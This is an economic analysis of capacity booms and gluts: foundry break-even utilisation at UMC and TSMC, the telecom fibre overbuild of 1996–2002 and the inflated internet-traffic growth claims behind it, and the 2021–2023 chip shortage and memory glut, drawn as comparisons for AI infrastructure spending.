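TSMC remained cautious after its orders returned. In 2003 it sold more wafers than in 2000, yet its capital expenditure was 64% lower. By the last quarter of 2003 its fabs were running at 101% of capacity, and it planned to spend about $2 billion in 2004, up from $1.1 billion in 2003. In the filing that announced this increase, TSMC also warned that chip companies seemed to be expanding aggressively again, as they had in 2000. TSMC has spent far more since 2022, though some critics argue that it still builds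 too little for AI.

### When a half-empty fab loses money

A foundry breaks even when its wafer revenue, minus materials and other costs that vary with output, covers its fixed costs. UMC's 2001 accounts contain enough detail to estimate the utilisation at which this happens.

UMC's revenue that year was NT$69.8 billion. About 82.5% of its manufacturing costs were fixed or nearly fixed. If research, sales and administration costs were also fixed, its fixed costs came to NT$65.6 billion. Of that, NT$34.4 billion was depreciation, the yearly charge for plant and machines already bought, and the other NT$31.2 billion covered costs such as staff, maintenance and research. The remaining NT$10.6 billion of its total costs, for items such as raw wafers, varied with output.

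At 46.6% utilisation, each percentage point brought in about NT$1.50 billion of revenue and cost NT$0.23 billion in materials and the like, leaving NT$1.27 billion towards fixed costs. Dividing 65.6 by 1.27 gives a break-even point of about 52%. At the same price per wafer, UMC's operating result at other levels would have been:

| Utilisation | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Variable costs | Fixed costs | Operating result |
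|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 53.9 | 8.2 | 65.6 | −19.9 |
| 46.6% (actual) | 69.8 | 10.6 | 65.6 | −6.4 |
| 52% | 77.4 | 11.7 | 65.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 112.4 | 17.1 | 65.6 | +29.7 |
| 100% | 149.8 | 22.7 | 65.6 | +61.4 |

Depreciation counts as a cost in the accounts, but the cash was spent when the equipment was bought. Without depreciation, UMC would have broken even at about 25% capacity utilization. This is why UMC could make an operating loss in 2001 and still take in NT$40.2 billion in cash from its operations, almost enough to pay for that year's capital expenditure. A foundry with little debt can survive a long slump, whereas the memory makers of 2008 were losing cash on every chip.

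The same calculation for 2002 gives a higher break-even point, about 65%, because UMC was earning less on each wafer and its depreciation had gone up. Its utilisation that year was also 65%, and its operating profit was close to zero. A company that keeps installing machines during a slump therefore needs a stronger recovery to become profitable again.

TSMC could make a profit at lower utilisation. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2001, when utilisation was 44%, and a larger one the next quarter at 41%. It earned about a quarter more per wafer than UMC that year, so each wafer covered more of its fixed costs. But under American accounting rules, which among other things required larger charges for past acquisitions, TSMC's operating profit for 2001 became a loss of NT$21.7 billion.

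### The collapse and rebound of 2009

The next foundry slump was about as deep but much shorter. In the first quarter of 2009, TSMC's revenue fell by 38.8% from the previous quarter, the steepest drop in its history, and its utilisation fell below 40%. Shipments fell by 42%, so the loss was again almost entirely in volume. In TSMC's *Q1 FY2009 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), chief executive Rick Tsai said pricing pressure was strong but TSMC had held its prices reasonably well.

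Tsai also gave figures that show the bullwhip effect. In the last quarter of 2008, American consumption of electronics was about 8% lower than a year earlier. Shipments of electronics were down about 10%, chip shipments about 20%, and foundry shipments 30 to 40%. Once companies had run down their stocks, they had to order again, even though consumption hadn't recovered.

TSMC's revenue rose from NT$39.5 billion in the first quarter of 2009 to about NT$74 billion in the second, based on the half-year total in TSMC (2009), and its utilisation passed 70%. In 2001, utilisation had stayed at or below 50% for three quarters. TSMC probably recovered faster in 2009 partly because it had not just expanded hugely. It expected its capacity to grow by 6% that year, compared with 28% in 2001. Low utilisation in a single quarter is therefore weak evidence that an industry has overbuilt.

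TSMC's management didn't foresee the speed of the rebound either. In February 2009, DigiTimes (2009) reported that Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and chairman, expected no recovery in the chip industry until 2012. TSMC spent only $166 million on capital investment in the first quarter, but it kept to its plan of $1.5 billion for the year, with about 70% due in the second half. Chang took over again as chief executive later that year, and TSMC soon raised its capital investment, whereas after 2001 it had kept cutting for two more years.

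### Deposits, empty shells and reusable machines

Foundries have several ways to protect themselves from a slump, some of which they were already using before 2001. One is to make customers pay in advance. UMC offered two kinds of contract. Under a deposit agreement, a customer paid cash for an option on future capacity, and UMC deducted the deposit from the price of the wafers as it delivered them. A customer that didn't use the capacity lost its deposit, though UMC sometimes let another customer take its place. Under a reciprocal commitment agreement, the customer promised to pay for a set amount of capacity and UMC promised to supply it.

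A deposit mainly shifts some of the loss from the foundry to the customer. Suppose a customer needs $10 million of wafers but reserves $20 million in case supply is short, and pays a 10% deposit. If it doesn't need the extra wafers, it loses $1 million, and the foundry has built capacity for $10 million of wafers that nobody wants. A larger deposit would discourage the customer from reserving so much, which could limit overbuilding. But customers that sincerely overestimate demand will pay the deposit anyway. In practice, deposits were small. TSMC held about $23 million of them at the end of 2003, equal to 2% of its capital expenditure that year.

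Joint ownership spreads the loss in a similar way. In 1995 UMC set up three foundry ventures with 11 chip design companies, which supplied part of the capital. TSMC and Philips together had to buy at least 70% of the full capacity of a fab they part-owned in Singapore. That guaranteed the fab's income, but the two companies had to find a use for the wafers.

Using the same machines for different products can reduce idle capacity. During 2001, computer chips rose from 32% to 57% of TSMC's sales, while communications chips fell from 31% to 20%. TSMC's revenue from computer chips grew by about half between the first and last quarters, even though its total sales fell. Foundries can also move machines, and in 2004 TSMC got permission to ship some from Taiwan to a new fab in Shanghai.

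This works only if demand for something else is growing and the machines are advanced enough to make it. Late in 2001, TSMC was using about 80% of its capacity for its most advanced processes but between 40% and 50% of its capacity overall, according to Burggraaf. Its older machines could not do the more advanced work. In early 2009 there was hardly any other work to switch to, as TSMC's sales of computer chips fell by 54% in a single quarter, communications chips by 37% and consumer chips by 34%.

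Of these defences, building in stages does the most to limit an overshoot. The foundry finishes the shell but buys the machines only when it has better evidence of demand, so neither it nor its customers have to pay for the capacity it puts off. TSMC's first 12-inch fab had capacity for about 3,400 wafers a month at the end of 2001, 11,500 a year later and 31,800 at the end of 2003. UMC had promised to invest up to $630 million in Singapore but had put in only $161 million two years after signing the agreement.

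An empty shell ties up money, but it lets a foundry respond quickly when demand returns. In spring 2009, TSMC had clean rooms ready at its newest fab and planned to start moving machines in around midyear. But if many chipmakers have shells ready, they may all order machines at the same time. UMC put the wait for machines at as much as 6 to 12 months when demand was hard to predict, and machines ordered at the same time could all arrive after demand had peaked.

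## The telecom-fibre overbuild of 1996 to 2002

TSMC's sales of communications chips fell sharply in 2001, as telephone and internet companies cut back on building networks. Over the previous few years, these companies had laid far more optical fibre (glass strands that carry data as pulses of light) than they could use. The case is a useful comparison for AI because many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt even though the demand was real. Internet traffic roughly doubled each year during both the boom and the bust.

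### The 1996 Act and the start of the boom

Before the boom, long-distance carriers added fibre slowly. The US telecom regulator, the FCC (1996), estimated that their total fibre grew by about 8% in 1995.

In February 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which aimed to bring competition to every part of the telephone business. It required local telephone companies, most of them regional monopolies, to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. It also allowed the regional companies to sell long-distance service once they had opened their own markets to competitors. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They trace both to changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly uncertain and ultimately highly inaccurate.

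The Telecommunications Act of 1996 probably did less to cause the fibre glut than its timing suggests. The worst overbuilding was in long-distance networks, which the United States barely regulated. *The Failure of Good Intentions* (Sidak, 2003) argues that companies built too little in local networks, where regulators set the prices that newcomers paid to lease lines. Sidak opposed those price rules, but engineers also saw a local shortage. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* places the bottleneck in the access network, the lines that connect individual homes and offices.

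That shortage made the long-distance surplus worse, because data can't fill a cable between cities unless it can reach customers. Most internet users in 2000 still connected by slow modem over ordinary telephone lines. Many companies ran out of money before building the last stretch, so their cable often stopped a few yards from the buildings it was meant to serve, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

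### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In February 1997 UUNET, the largest internet provider and a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, announced a network expansion costing about $300 million. It said traffic on its backbone, the main long-distance part of its network, was "almost doubling every quarter" (UUNET, 1997). In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* said traffic on the whole internet was doubling every 100 days, and credited the estimate to UUNET. The Associated Press then reported it as the government's own finding.

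Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, checked the claim against what data they could find. The US National Science Foundation paid for the internet backbone until the end of 1994, so good records existed for that period. For later years they pieced together estimates, which is why the table gives ranges. The figures up to 2000 come from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), and the last row comes from Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*.

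| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Multiple of the year before (from the middle of each range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | no figure for 1995 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 2.0 |

Traffic grew about 92-fold between December 1994 and December 1996, or one doubling every 112 days. UUNET's claim had therefore been nearly true for those two years, but it was going out of date just as the company published it. From 1997 traffic again roughly doubled each year, as it had in the early 1990s, though Coffman and Odlyzko count any annual growth between 70% and 150% as "doubling".

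A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, in a year. The gap between the two rates widens quickly:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6 | 158 | 1,978 |
| Ratio between them | 6 | 39 | 247 |

A carrier that planned three years ahead by assuming traffic would double every 100 days would have expected about 247 times too much traffic. Even if traffic had grown by 150% a year, the top of the range, the forecast would have been about 127 times too high. From December 1997 traffic levels, the assumed growth rate implied 5 to 8 million terabytes a month by December 2000. Actual traffic that month was at most 35,000 terabytes.

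Simple arithmetic, without any traffic data, was enough to cast doubt on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that after six years of such growth, each of 500 million users would have been sending or receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet late in 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was building a national fibre network, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

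Odlyzko (2010) concluded that when UUNET's managers made growth claims from 1997 to 2001, they mostly meant the capacity of UUNET's own network, while the press and public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. According to another message from Odlyzko, Mike O'Dell of UUNET wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. If both figures described UUNET's network, its capacity per unit of traffic had quadrupled in a year, and the growth UUNET boasted of was a sign of a growing surplus.

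### Why insiders kept quiet

Odlyzko later asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. By his summary, most of those who had worked on large networks since the early 1990s knew by the end of the decade that the claim was false. They could see how much traffic other networks exchanged with theirs, and equipment suppliers told them about deliveries. Some said nothing out of loyalty to colleagues in a small profession. The claim was also useful to them, because nobody examined expansion plans closely while people believed the internet was growing explosively. Managers at Genuity, another large provider, feared that publishing a lower growth rate would make the company look as if it was losing customers to rivals.

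AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold each year, although AT&T's own researchers had found that it doubled. The company's traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, but measured against the tenfold rate its share appeared to be falling by more than half. Odlyzko explained this to the unit at the end of 2000, and many there seemed disappointed, partly because a story about losing ground had helped them get money from head office. If every carrier compares its growth with an inflated rate for the market, all of them can believe they are falling behind at once, and all have a reason to build faster.

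Many people also believed that users would fill any new capacity as soon as it opened. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998, it reported brisk use in a press release and cited suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On a typical weekday, utilisation dropped from nearly 60% to about 34%.

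### Why capacity outgrew even the real traffic

An error in the traffic forecast would have produced some surplus in any industry. Two features of fibre made the surplus enormous.

The first was a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own stream of data. A strand that carried a single channel of 2.5 gigabits a second could, with the best equipment of 2002, carry 80 channels of 10 gigabits each, which is 320 times as much, or slightly more than eight doublings. If traffic doubled every year, a carrier with one full strand could meet eight years of growth by changing the equipment, without laying more fibre. At the false rate of a doubling every 100 days, the same upgrade would last only about two years and three months, so even this equipment seemed likely to be inadequate soon.

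Odlyzko estimated that all the traffic on US internet backbones in late 2002 averaged about 300 gigabits a second, less than half of what one fully equipped fibre strand could carry. A single strand could not have carried it all, because the traffic ran between many different cities.

Extra strands also cost little once a trench was open. Carriers spent far more on digging and on the right to cross other people's land than on fibre, according to Laser Focus World. In cities a network could cost $1 million a mile or more. If a mile of trench costs $200,000 and each strand in it costs $100, installing a cable with 96 strands costs about $210,000 a mile, and installing one with 432 strands costs about $243,000. The carrier gets four and a half times as many strands for 16% more money, and avoids digging again later. Carriers laid cables with up to 432 strands, often with empty ducts beside them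 for more.

Each carrier had good reason to lay spare strands, but the industry as a whole dug more trenches along the same routes than made sense. About 40 companies had internet backbones, many of which ran in parallel between the same large cities. Channel Futures' *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues* describes Metromedia Fiber, Frontier and IXC expanding at the same time. A consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fibre next to what another had laid the month before. The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

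Rivalry alone might have led companies to lay two or three times as many cables as a route needed. But each cable held hundreds of strands, and each strand could carry dozens of channels, so a moderate excess of cables became an immense excess of potential capacity. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion.

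### How much of the fibre was in use

A fibre strand is lit if equipment is sending light through it, and dark if not. Estimates of the lit share varied widely. Deseret News gave 5% in 2001, while Channel Futures (2001) gave 20% for the United States. In *Is too much fiber not enough?*, Hardy (2002) cited an estimate of 35% from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, and found that people often confused the share of strands that were lit with the share of lit capacity that was carrying traffic.

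Merrill Lynch estimated that traffic used an average of 6.6% of lit capacity in 2000 and 10.7% in 2002. The historical average was only about 15%, because carriers build for the busiest hour and keep spare routes in case a cable breaks. Odlyzko adds that users pay for mostly idle links because they want quick responses. At 15% utilisation, the lit networks of 2000 could have carried about 2.3 times their actual traffic, and those of 2002 about 1.4 times. By this measure, the surplus was serious but not vast, and it was already shrinking.

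Fibre makers went further and denied that there was a glut at all. OFS, one of the largest, argued that peak traffic was ten times the average. With average use at 10.7% of capacity, that would put peaks at 107%, so the networks should have been about to run out. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was five or six, which puts peaks at 54 to 64% of capacity, below the 70% at which planners usually start adding more. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade body, warned that some callers would soon get no dial tone. The consultancy TeleChoice thought the dark fibre could run out by 2004. It had found that more than 63% of routes between major US cities were at or near capacity, according to *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001).

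Prices are better evidence than any of these estimates. A real shortage would have pushed them up, but the average price of access to long-distance fibre fell by another 55% in the United States and 49% in Europe in the year to mid-2004, according to Wired (2004).

As the makers argued, dark fibre was partly a planned reserve, but it still affected prices. A carrier could light another strand, or another channel on a strand already in use, for the cost of the equipment alone. Sellers of lit capacity could not charge much more than that for long, because rivals would light more of their own fibre. Even when the surplus of lit capacity was small, carriers could light a very large reserve whenever prices rose.

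### Falling prices and bankruptcies

Prices fell even more steeply at first. A ten-year contract for a line able to carry nearly 600 telephone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001, according to the phone company IDT. Lease prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% in two years, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by Light Reading. The price of a year's lease on a 155-megabit line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million to $200,000.

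Growth in traffic could not make up for such falls in price. A carrier whose traffic doubles while its price drops by 55% loses 10% of its revenue. Internet traffic had also never earned much for its volume, so even an accurate traffic forecast would have been a poor guide to revenue. In 2000 the US internet carried between 38% and 66% as much data as long-distance telephone calls, by Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, but it brought in less than $25 billion, compared with around $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Mobile phones earned about $49 billion while carrying a small fraction as much traffic as the internet.

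Many of the newer carriers had built with borrowed money. For example, a carrier might owe $1 billion at 10% interest, earn $150 million a year from its lines and spend $30 million running them. After paying $100 million in interest, it keeps $20 million. If prices halve, it has only $45 million left for interest and defaults. Like a fab in a glut, the network is still worth running, so its capacity stays on the market.

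There had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the telecom sector by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM. Global Crossing, which had raised $15 billion for a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. On 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it would restate its accounts, according to the company's *Report of Investigation*. It had improperly recorded $3.8 billion as capital expenditure, and its bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time, according to the University of New Mexico. The false accounts had made WorldCom look profitable during the price war, which may have encouraged rivals and lenders to keep going.

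Carriers then cut their spending sharply, and some probably cut more than their traffic justified. OFS told Hardy that carriers were trying to satisfy investors, who saw any new order as foolish. OFS sold fibre, so it had a reason to criticise the cuts, but an engineering manager at the carrier Broadwing said that Broadwing was now running much closer to its limits than before.

Worldwide demand for fibre halved in 2002 to about 55 million kilometres, according to figures from the fibre maker Corning cited in Graydon (2003). One analyst estimated that US internet traffic still grew by 85% that year, after doubling in 2001. This slowdown in traffic growth was too small for the accelerator principle to explain the drop in fibre demand. The main causes were the stock of unused fibre and the lack of money.

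### What happened to the suppliers

During the boom, equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment, which is called vendor financing (Nvidia supports some of its customers in comparable ways). Suppose a supplier makes equipment for $60, sells it to a new carrier for $100 and lends the carrier the whole price. The supplier reports a $40 profit. If the carrier fails before repaying anything, the supplier writes off the $100 loan and has lost the $60 it spent making the equipment. Until then, the supplier's revenue is the same as if the carrier had paid with its own money, so the loans exaggerate demand and add to the risk.

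Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, extended $8.1 billion in credit, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Over its fiscal years 2001 and 2002 it set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans, only about an eighth of its net losses. The Associated Press' *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002) puts those losses at $16.2 billion and $11.8 billion, and reports that revenue fell from $21.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The collapse in sales and the cost of shrinking the company did more damage than the loans, although the loans had helped create the sales that Lucent lost.

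Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, also lent to its customers. It lost about $27 billion in 2001, much of it from writing down companies it had bought at boom prices. It never fully recovered, and filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

Cisco, the largest maker of the routers that direct internet traffic, made customer loans too, but its best-known loss was on inventory. Parts were scarce in 2000, so Cisco built up stocks and committed to buying more. Its sales then fell by 30% in a single quarter in early 2001, leaving it with more parts than it needed, and it wrote down about $2.25 billion of inventory. Cisco had plenty of cash and survived.

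Companies further up the supply chain fared worse. Corning idled plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, reported a loss for 2001 that the newspaper put at $56 billion and *Is Fiber Glut Real?* put at $50.6 billion. Most of the loss reflected the fallen value of companies that JDS Uniphase had bought with its own overpriced shares, so it is a poor measure of how many components the industry had overproduced.

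### Who ended up with the fibre

Bankruptcy wiped out debts but left the cables in the ground. In March 2003 Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia were offering $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing. Sidak calculates that this valued the whole company, excluding any debt it kept, at $406.5 million, less than three cents per dollar invested in its network. Hutchison later withdrew and its partner completed the purchase. Level 3, which had survived the crash, bought Global Crossing in 2011. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006.

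A discount like this lowers what the owner needs to charge. To earn 10% a year on $15 billion, Global Crossing's network needed to make $1.5 billion a year. At the new valuation, it needed to make only $41 million. The buyers could therefore make money at prices that had ruined the builders, and carriers that still had their old debts had to compete with them. Users benefited from years of cheap bandwidth.

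The fibre came into use slowly. TeleGeography estimated around the end of 2002 that carriers had lit 10% of strands and 10% of the channels on those, or about 1% of the potential capacity. If lit capacity had then doubled every year in line with traffic, carriers would have needed between six and seven years to use the rest. At the 50% annual traffic growth that Merrill Lynch forecast, they would have needed more than eleven. Undersea cables had less spare capacity because they can power only a limited number of amplifiers. Carriers had lit about 22% of the potential capacity across the Atlantic, but less than 4% on routes within Asia.

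Carriers laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles in the United States, the most since 2000, according to Communications of the ACM, while much of the older capacity was still unused.

Carriers needed new fibre partly because the old strands were in the wrong places. The surplus was largest between major cities and smaller in local networks, where connections were scarce. Some of the old fibre was also the wrong type. Strands that needed extra equipment to carry 10 gigabits a second on each channel were likely to be useless at 40, so replacing them could be cheaper than lighting them. An industry analyst told Hardy that engineers might design fibre to last 25 or 30 years, but that a carrier might want to lay new cable over it after 10 or 15.

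Most of the surplus fibre could sit unused at little cost until demand grew, which may not be true of ageing AI chips. Unlit fibre uses no power, and carriers had put off buying most of the expensive electronics until they needed them. Equipment already in service became obsolete much faster. Around 2002, operators shut down TAT-8, the first fibre cable across the Atlantic, which had opened in 1988. It still worked, but its total capacity was 560 megabits a second, and a single channel on a newer cable could carry about 18 times as much.

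## The chip shortage and glut of 2021–2023

The fibre surplus took many years to clear, but the chip industry's next big swing was much faster. In late 2021, many manufacturers had less than a week's stock of the chips they found hardest to buy. By the following summer, Micron and Nvidia were making more chips than they could sell. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* describes a supply chain that "swung from severe shortage to excess" in 2022.

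### From cancelled orders to rationing

In the second quarter of 2020 the pandemic closed car plants, and carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a long slump. People working and studying at home bought laptops, monitors and games consoles, and foundries reassigned the carmakers' capacity to chips for those products. Car sales recovered in the third quarter, sooner than carmakers had expected. By the end of the year, carmakers were trying to order again from fabs that had no room. Fabs ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 until the end of 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022).

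During 2021, factory fires, winter storms and COVID-19 closures reduced chip output further. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars that year than expected. The U.S. Department of Commerce cites analysts who put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion, or about $26,000 a car, though many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars each. A carmaker short of chips has good reason to order more than it needs, because a spare chip costs far less than a lost sale.

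Longer waits also inflated orders. The average lead time for a chip rose from about three months before the pandemic to about six in the first half of 2022. A buyer that uses 100 chips a week needs 1,300 on order at any moment if the lead time is 13 weeks, and 2,600 if it is 26 weeks. It therefore orders an extra 1,300 chips as the lead time grows, even if it places no duplicate orders. When the lead time falls back to 13 weeks, the buyer can stop ordering for 13 weeks without running out.

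Nvidia's outstanding commitments to buy chips and other supplies rose from $4.79 billion to $9.22 billion in the year to July 2022, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, which attributes the rise to longer lead times. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was only 3% higher than a year before.

Suppliers rationed their output, and many asked customers for long-term contracts or cash in advance. By July 2022 Nvidia had $3.14 billion in prepaid supply agreements. Carmakers, which had mostly bought chips through their parts suppliers, began dealing directly with chipmakers. Ford announced a partnership with the foundry GlobalFoundries, and General Motors announced one with seven chipmakers.

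Chipmakers also expanded. They had never spent more than $115 billion on capital investment in a year before 2021, but the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast nearly $150 billion for 2021 and more than that for 2022. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected some of the new capacity to open as early as the second half of 2022, but by then demand for many kinds of chip had fallen.

### The Commerce Department's survey

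In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for information about the shortage, and more than 150 companies replied. Buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021, while their median demand had risen by as much as 17%. With so little stock, a buyer's factory would have to stop work if an overseas chip plant closed for two or three weeks.

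The stock figures cover only the chips that were hardest to get. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* reports that they cover 160 components, and Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* reports that they come from 25 chip users. Buyers picked these chips for the survey because they were scarce in 2021, so the 2021 figure was bound to be low. The survey is good evidence that some factories were close to stopping, but weak evidence of how many chips companies held overall.

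Most of the scarce chips used old technology. Engineers label manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser ones. The department found shortages of microcontrollers (small processors that control things like car windows and medical pumps) made on 40 to 250 nanometre processes, and of power and sensor chips made on processes as large as 800 nanometres. The newest phone and AI processors at the time were made on 5 or 7 nanometre processes.

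Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the survey found no evidence of hoarding. Low inventories support that finding, but they don't rule out double ordering. While chips are scarce, extra orders stay in the supplier's backlog, and they become inventory only when the supplier catches up. The 17% rise in demand may also include some inflated orders, because it is based on what buyers said they needed.

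The companies that replied did not expect the shortage to end within six months. They were probably right about the chips they were asked about, but the glut began in other chips.

### The turn in mid-2022

Many households had bought a computer in 2020 or 2021 and didn't need another, and inflation left them with less to spend. Micron's revenue fell from $8.64 billion in the quarter ending in early June 2022 to $6.64 billion in the next, according to a company announcement carried by TechPowerUp. Nvidia's revenue from gaming chips fell by 44% in the quarter to July. In the last quarter of 2022, Samsung's chip division made 97% less profit than a year earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Semiconductor Escapes 'Deficit Crisis'*.

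TSMC's orders held up for about another six months. It shipped 3.70 million wafers in the last quarter of 2022 and 2.90 million in the third quarter of 2023. In January 2023 TSMC still expected slight growth for the year, according to the Taipei Times (2023), but its revenue fell 8.7% in US dollars.

The bullwhip effect made chip orders fall more than chip use. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) put the 2023 drop in sales at a little over 10% for computers and around 5% for smartphones. Micron's revenue roughly halved, partly because its customers were using up the memory they had stockpiled.

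### Losses and production cuts in memory

The table uses figures from NECN for Samsung, SK hynix (2024) and Micron (2023). Micron's fiscal years end around the beginning of September.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division, operating result | profit of over 23 trillion won | loss of 14.88 trillion won |
| SK Hynix, operating result | profit of 6.81 trillion won | loss of 7.73 trillion won |
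| Micron, net result | profit of $8.69 billion | loss of $5.83 billion |

Together, the three companies lost more than $20 billion in 2023 (at about 1,330 won to the dollar), although Samsung's figure also covers its foundry and processor businesses. SK Hynix's worst quarter was the first of 2023, when it lost 3.40 trillion won on revenue of 5.09 trillion won.

Micron's DRAM revenue fell by 51% in fiscal 2023. If it had sold as many bits as the year before, its average price would have halved, about as large a fall as in 2008 and 2009. Its inventories grew from $6.66 billion in September 2022 to $8.24 billion in June 2023, even after $1.83 billion of write-downs (Micron, 2023). At the rate Micron was then selling, the June inventory was nearly six months' supply.

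This time the memory makers cut production early. Micron announced in late 2022 that it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and by June 2023 the cut was approaching 30%. It also cut its spending on chipmaking machines by nearly half. SK Hynix reduced output for about a year. Samsung's cuts helped narrow its losses late in 2023, but it kept building for the next upturn. Samsung (2024) reported that its chip division spent 48.4 trillion won on capital investment in 2023, more than three times the division's loss that year.

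As a result, buyers didn't get the large amount of extra memory that earlier gluts had brought. In September 2023 Micron expected the industry to produce fewer DRAM bits that year than in 2022, while demand grew by around 5%. Customers were filling the gap from existing stocks.

Some of the cuts also reduced capacity for the long term. Micron moved idle machines to its newest processes, which need more steps per wafer, so the same machines could process fewer wafers. It expected to start far fewer wafers than in 2022 "for the foreseeable future" and warned that restoring capacity would take a long time.

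By September 2023 Micron thought prices had reached their lowest point, and some customers were buying extra memory while it was cheap. SK Hynix made an operating profit in the last quarter of 2023 after four quarters of losses, and Samsung's DRAM business also returned to profit. The glut had lasted about a year and a half. SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, promised cautious investment to avoid another glut, according to Daum's *SK hynix swings to profit, remains cautious on facilities investment*.

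### Fewer wafers at TSMC, but higher revenue from each

TSMC's slump followed the pattern of 2001 but was much milder. It shipped 12.0 million wafers in 2023, 21% fewer than in 2022, but its revenue in New Taiwan dollars fell by only 4.5%, according to TSMC (2024). Revenue per wafer rose by about 21%, mostly because TSMC made a larger share of its wafers with its newest and most expensive processes.

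TSMC attributed part of the fall in its gross margin, from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023, to lower utilisation, but did not publish a utilisation rate. If its fabs had been full in 2022 and it had added no capacity, they would have run at about 79% of capacity in 2023, and any new capacity would lower that figure. TSMC's utilisation averaged 51% in 2001.

The idle capacity was unevenly spread. Revenue from the 7-nanometre process fell by about a third as phone and computer makers used up their stocks and delayed new products, while revenue from the newer 5-nanometre process rose by about a fifth.

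TSMC cut its capital expenditure from $36.29 billion in 2022 to $30.45 billion in 2023, according to TrendForce. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company had spent less than planned because of uncertainty about the near future, Mobile World Live reported. Spending fell throughout 2023, from $9.94 billion in the first quarter to $5.24 billion in the last, when customers were already short of AI chips.

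### Nvidia's inventory busts of 2018 and 2022

Nvidia has twice had too many chips after a cryptocurrency boom. Some cryptocurrencies reward people, called miners, for running huge numbers of calculations, which Nvidia's gaming chips did well. Miners bought so many of these chips in 2017 that gamers faced shortages. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, shops and distributors were left with unsold stock.

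Nvidia stopped making some chips for a quarter so that sellers could clear their stock. According to Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*, its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected the problem to last one or two quarters, but recovery took much longer. Nvidia's sales fell to $2.21 billion in the quarter to January 2019, and in February 2020 it forecast only $3.00 billion for the next quarter, still less than the $3.21 billion of two years before. Nvidia's *2020 Annual Report* also blames a pause in spending by hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest fleets of data centres) and worsening trade relations with China.

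The 2022 slump began in the same market. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion in two quarters. Nvidia said it could not tell how much of the fall was due to cryptocurrency miners, because it could not see who bought its gaming chips from shops.

The table compares the two busts using Nvidia's fiscal 2019 annual report, *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results*, and *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*.

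| | 2018–19 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue before the fall | $3.18 billion | $8.29 billion |
| Lowest quarterly revenue | $2.21 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Fall in revenue | 31% in one quarter | 28% in two quarters |
| Inventory charges for the fiscal year | $270 million | $2.17 billion |
| Charges as a share of the year's revenue | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Stock at the end of the fiscal year | 143 days' sales | 212 days' sales |

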